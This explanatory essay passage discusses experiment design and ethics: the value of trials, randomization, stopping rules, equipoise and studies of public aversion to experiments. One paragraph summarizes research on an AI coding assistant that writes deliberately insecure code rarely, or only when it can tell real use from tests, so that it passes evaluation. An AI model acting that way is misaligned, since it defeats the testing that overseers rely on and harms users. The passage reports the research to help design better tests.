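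Always taking the best-looking option may also be less harmful than the theory suggests. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated decision markets that did this. The artificial traders learned to manipulate the forecasts, as theory predicts, but the decisions were often surprisingly good. Human traders with more at stake might do more damage.

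Finally, honest experts can be wrong. If they believe solar always loses money, a company that builds only what they recommend may never discover the mistake, just as the tax office's formula never found the online sellers.

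## When is it worth giving people the option believed worse?

A company whose experts wrongly believe that solar plants always lose money may have to build one to learn that they are wrong. The loss it expects on the plant is the price of that information. Overseers face a similar choice whenever they can try a new system on some people before deciding what everyone else will get.

Suppose a health service is considering a new system for setting drug doses. On the service's scale of patients' health, there is a 40% chance that the new system is 4 units better per patient than the old one and a 60% chance that it is 4 units worse. On average it looks worse by

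0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8.

If the service had to decide today, it would keep the old system. But suppose it can first give the new one to n patients, whose results will show which system is better. Those patients lose an expected total of 0.8n. The service then switches only if the new system is better, so each later patient has a 40% chance of gaining 4, an average gain of 1.6. The trial is therefore worth running if there are more than n/2 later patients, which means at least 51 for a trial on 100.

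The trial is valuable because the service is unsure which system is better. If it thought the new system had only a 10% chance of being better, each trial patient would lose 3.2 on average and each later patient would gain 0.4. The service would then need more than eight later patients for every trial patient for the trial to be worthwhile.

Real trials rarely give conclusive results. Suppose patients' results vary with a standard deviation of 20, which makes a difference of 4 hard to detect. The service compares n patients on the new system with n on the old one, then adopts whichever is more likely to be better.

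| Patients given the new system | Cost of the trial | Gain per later patient | Net gain with 100 later patients | Net gain with 1,000 later patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 20 | 0.68 | 48 | 656 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.29 | 49 | 1,214 |
| 400 | 320 | 1.59 | −161 | 1,271 |

With 1,000 later patients, the largest of the three trials is the best, but only slightly better than one a quarter of its size. With 100 later patients, the largest trial is a mistake, because even perfect information would be worth only 160.

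### Why draw the patients by lot?

This calculation doesn't require a lottery. The service could choose the patients it would learn the most from, or match two groups as closely as possible by age and illness. According to *Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments with the Gram-Schmidt Walk Design* (2019), the idea of seeking the most balanced groups is older than that of randomizing.

*A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a decision maker who trusts her own beliefs never needs to randomize, because no lottery over assignments beats the best single assignment. If every participant's result is useful to her, one fixed assignment is strictly best for almost any beliefs she might hold.

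Researchers nevertheless go to great trouble to randomize. Banerjee and colleagues explain this by supposing that the decision maker has an audience, such as a drug regulator or a journal's referees. She puts weight λ on the result she expects and 1 − λ on the result the most pessimistic audience member expects. The audience can also represent her own doubts.

To see why the audience matters, suppose the service hand-picks 50 of its 100 clinics to try the new system. A skeptic believes that treatment succeeds half the time under the old system at every clinic, and half the time under the new one at the chosen 50. The skeptic also believes that at the other 50, the new system either always works or always fails, with equal probability. The skeptic can't learn which from the trial, and so expects a success rate of 50% whatever the service decides afterwards. If the service knew the truth, it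 would adopt the new system only if that system worked at the other clinics, and the skeptic would expect a success rate of 62.5%.

Picking different clinics by hand would only open the trial to a different skeptic's objection. If the service draws the clinics by lot, the trial will include about 25 of the 50 that worry any such skeptic, and their results will settle the question.

Banerjee and colleagues show that a standard randomized trial with N participants loses at most √(1/N) compared with a perfectly informed decision, whatever anyone believes. If the audience includes beliefs like the skeptic's, any fixed assignment loses more than (1 − λ)/8, where λ is the weight the decision maker gives herself and 1 − λ is the weight she gives the audience. Randomizing is therefore certain to be better with more than 256 participants if the two weights are equal, or with at least 6,400 if the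 audience gets only a tenth of the weight.

This roughly matches what researchers do. The first safety trials of a drug use few volunteers and don't randomize, while later trials are randomized because they have to convince regulators. A firm may test a prototype on chosen customers, but it randomizes online advertisements because it has many observations. The match is only weak evidence for the theory, since randomizing is also much easier online than in a factory.

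The argument depends on the skeptic forming a view before the draw. Banerjee and colleagues note that the economist Maximilian Kasy assumed in 2016 that the skeptic judges after seeing the draw, and found randomizing useless, much as random inspections are useless against a thief who watches the inspector set out. *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design* (2020) also attributes the benefit to the researcher moving first. In practice, a lottery can persuade skeptics to accept a procedure in advance, but they can always examine the draw afterwards and complain that, say, the richer clinics got the new system.

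The complaint might be right, because a single draw can produce badly matched groups. Researchers often draw several times and keep the most balanced result. Banerjee and colleagues find that a limited number of redraws does little harm, though redrawing is suspicious when an overseer does it in secret. With N participants, the loss from keeping the best of K draws is at most 2√(ln K / N). They suggest a limit of 100 draws, or the number of participants if that is smaller. With 100 draws, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one is among the 5% most balanced assignments. A researcher who redraws until the groups match perfectly may leave only one or two possible assignments, and so almost no randomness.

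Others defend randomizing without an audience:

- *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments* (2013) proves a "no free lunch" result. If researchers know nothing about how patients' characteristics affect their results, complete randomization gives the most precise estimate in the worst case.
- *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) rejects the view that Bayesian statistics leaves no role for randomization. It cites a leading Bayesian textbook, by Andrew Gelman and others, which argues that the way researchers collect data matters to Bayesians too.
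- A regulator might require a lottery to stop a drug company from giving its product to the healthiest patients. Banerjee and colleagues reply that a regulator with settled beliefs would rather dictate the assignment itself. That is true in their model, but a real regulator may find it easier to verify a draw than to choose a good assignment for every trial.

A fair draw doesn't help if a system behaves differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this worry to AI. In its example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times, deploys it only if it never writes deliberately insecure code, and then uses it 10,000 times. An assistant that aims to do damage but can't tell tests from real work does best to write insecure code in about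 one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if deployed, does damage about 10 times. If it can always recognize a test, it passes every time, and the company learns nothing about what it will do later. Mixing tests at random into real use removes timing as a clue, but the tests must still look real. Kovařík and colleagues also show that if some real tasks are unmistakably real, running more tests may not help expose the assistant.

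### The temptation to stop early

Suppose the health service plans to give the new system to 100 patients and compare them with 100 others. After 25 patients in each group, the new system is 3 units behind. The chance that it is better has fallen from 40% to 24%, so the expected loss from giving it to the remaining 75 patients is now 156 units, up from 60 when the service made its plan.

With 1,000 later patients, the service should still go on. The remaining results would be worth about 605 units, nearly four times the loss to the 75 patients. A service that cared equally about all its patients would find this decision easy. But the 75 patients are in its clinics now, while the people who would benefit are unknown and may not be ill yet. A doctor who has seen the results will find it hard to give the next patient the new system.

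Promising to finish the trial whatever happens would also be a mistake. If the service expected fewer than about 260 later patients, it should stop the trial after these results. The trial needs a stopping rule, which states in advance when the researchers will look at the results and which results will end the trial.

A stopping rule also guards against stopping too soon because a treatment looks good. Suppose two treatments are equally effective and researchers stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. If they check the results once, they have a 5% chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist. If they check five times at even intervals, the chance is about 14%, and with ten checks about 19%. Even when the treatment works, a trial stopped during a run of lucky results tends to exaggerate the benefit.

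Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Under a rule that Stuart Pocock published in 1977, a trial with five looks stops only if the p-value is below about 0.016. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule in 1979 that makes it almost impossible to stop at the first look but requires a p-value of only about 0.04 at the last.

Many medical trials also have an independent monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The board sees how each group is doing and advises the sponsor whether to continue, while the researchers treating the patients normally don't see the comparison. This makes the promise easier to keep, because the researchers can't react to results they haven't seen. The commitment is still imperfect, because boards usually treat stopping rules as guides and sponsors can ignore the boards' advice.

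In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack because they expected the drugs to prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave some patients a placebo, which those doctors would have considered the worse option. In 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, on the advice of the trial's monitoring board. By then, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the matching placebo.

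### Is an equal chance enough?

The patients who draw the worse system may object that the service treated them unfairly, even though everyone had the same chance. The economist Peter Diamond gave the classic defense of equal chances in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a treatment and there is only one dose. Giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it would each help one person, so a theory that only adds up people's expected welfare counts the two as equally good. Diamond preferred the coin because it gives Bob a chance.

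This defense creates a commitment problem, which the economist Mark Machina illustrated in 1989 with a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. After one child wins the toss, the other can point out that she would still rather toss a coin than hand over the treat. She has to accept the first result as final, because the same argument would justify another toss every time.

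Diamond's argument supports a lottery over picking patients by hand, but the health service could also give everyone the old system, so that all patients have the same prospects and get the same treatment. The case for the trial therefore has to rest on its benefits for later patients, and it is much stronger if the people who take the risk share in those benefits. In the trial with 100 patients in each group, each participant loses 0.4 on average. Joining is still worthwhile for a participant who will need treatment once more after the trial, because they gain 1.29 from better care, but not for one who will never need treatment again.

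David Lewis considers a harsher lottery in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). Courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even when the victim of the attempt survived only by luck. Lewis suggests that we might see this as a lottery in which everyone who attempts murder is sentenced to the same risk of the heavier punishment. The offenders are treated equally in the risk they face, but not in the punishment they receive. Lewis doesn't claim that the practice is just.

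His offenders at least did something to deserve the risk, but the health service's patients did not, so an equal share of the risk is a weaker justification unless they have agreed to take it. Trials that hand out something valuable face a similar complaint from the people who miss out. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* sets out the objection that if two households are equally poor, it is hard to justify giving money to only one. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some people in the control groups thought the random division was unfair. Diamond's defense applies if there isn't enough money for everyone, because some households have to go without anyway, but researchers who could pay every household need a better reason.

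Medical ethics requires more than giving patients equal chances. A doctor who thinks one treatment is better seems to betray a patient by leaving the choice to a draw. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed "clinical equipoise" as an answer. Under this standard, a trial can be ethical even if individual doctors prefer one treatment, as long as the expert community is honestly divided about which is better.

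This test can conflict with the calculation at the start. If 40% of specialists favor the new dosing system and 60% oppose it, the trial passes. But if every specialist thinks the new system has a 40% chance of being better, all of them would choose the old one for a patient today. On the most natural reading, equipoise then forbids the trial because the specialists are uncertain but not divided, even though the expected benefit to 51 later patients would make up for the expected loss to participants. Informed volunteers could reasonably agree to such a trial, but it is much harder to justify when people can't refuse.

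### Do people object to the experiment or to what it tests?

Public opposition can stop a trial even if the trial is fair. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions. Some participants rated a decision to print the precautions on doctors' badges, others rated a decision to put up posters, and the rest rated an experiment that assigned patients at random to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

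People also rated the experiment lower in most of the other settings, including genetic testing and retirement plans. About 18% of those whose comments the researchers analyzed complained that an experiment lacked consent or notice. Fewer than 1% made this complaint about a policy that applied to everyone, although nobody had asked for consent in that case either. The effect was about 30% smaller when the alternative was a walk-in clinic where patients got one of two drugs depending on which doctor was free.

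*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a restaurant randomly gives each customer a dessert containing either milk or peanuts. If 30% of people can't have milk and a different 30% can't have peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but the experiment is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments themselves. The right comparison is therefore between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of the policy they like less.

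Meyer's participants each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired people who had rated different policies to estimate how each person would rate the policy they liked less. In the seven settings they reanalyzed, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the less popular policy 3.44, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. They didn't reanalyze the hospital study, but they objected that only the director who ran the experiment had thought of both reminders, and that he withheld one from each patient without giving a reason.

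In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options, so the comparison required no estimates.

| Setting | Experiment | Each person's less-liked policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital safety reminders | 3.33 | 3.63 |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.47 | 3.86 |
| Genetic testing | 3.17 | 3.65 |
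| Retirement plans | 3.36 | 3.77 |
| Self-driving cars | 3.62 | 3.31 |

The experiment did worse in four of the five settings, even by the critics' standard. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. But while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, 37% ranked it as the best.

Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis found aversion to experiments when they repeated an original study, but not when they varied the scenarios. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* presents their work as a refutation. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the successful repetition confirms the effect and that the other six studies changed too much at once, for example by using six measures of opinion instead of one. On the fairest reading, some people do object to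 experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on the setting and the wording.

Ratings may also be a poor guide to what people would do. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) studied a German program that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. The options for encouraging households to take part were a letter about what they would lose by not doing so, a reminder inside the refrigerator, and an experiment comparing the two. Only 39% of participants called the experiment the most morally appropriate option, but 61% of another group said they would choose it. In a third group, who knew their answers might decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. Among 75 policymakers and practitioners, 67% chose it.

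The rise from 61% to 72% could be due to chance, but the gap between moral approval and choice is large. People in the last two groups could also be invited to earn money by predicting how many households would replace their refrigerators, which gave them a reason to want the information. Raising the probability of an invitation from 10% to 90% made little difference to their choices.

All these studies compared policies that the researchers expected people to find roughly equal. The health service, by contrast, would have to tell patients that it thinks the new system is probably worse, and opposition might well be stronger. Consent would also matter more, because the new system could harm patients in a way that a refrigerator reminder is very unlikely to.

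Politicians have their own reasons to avoid trials. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, which describes the experience of Norwegian government agencies, reports that officials found it easier to launch an uncertain program everywhere than to phase it in so that researchers could study it. Policymakers wanted to show that they could act and worried that the public wouldn't accept randomization.
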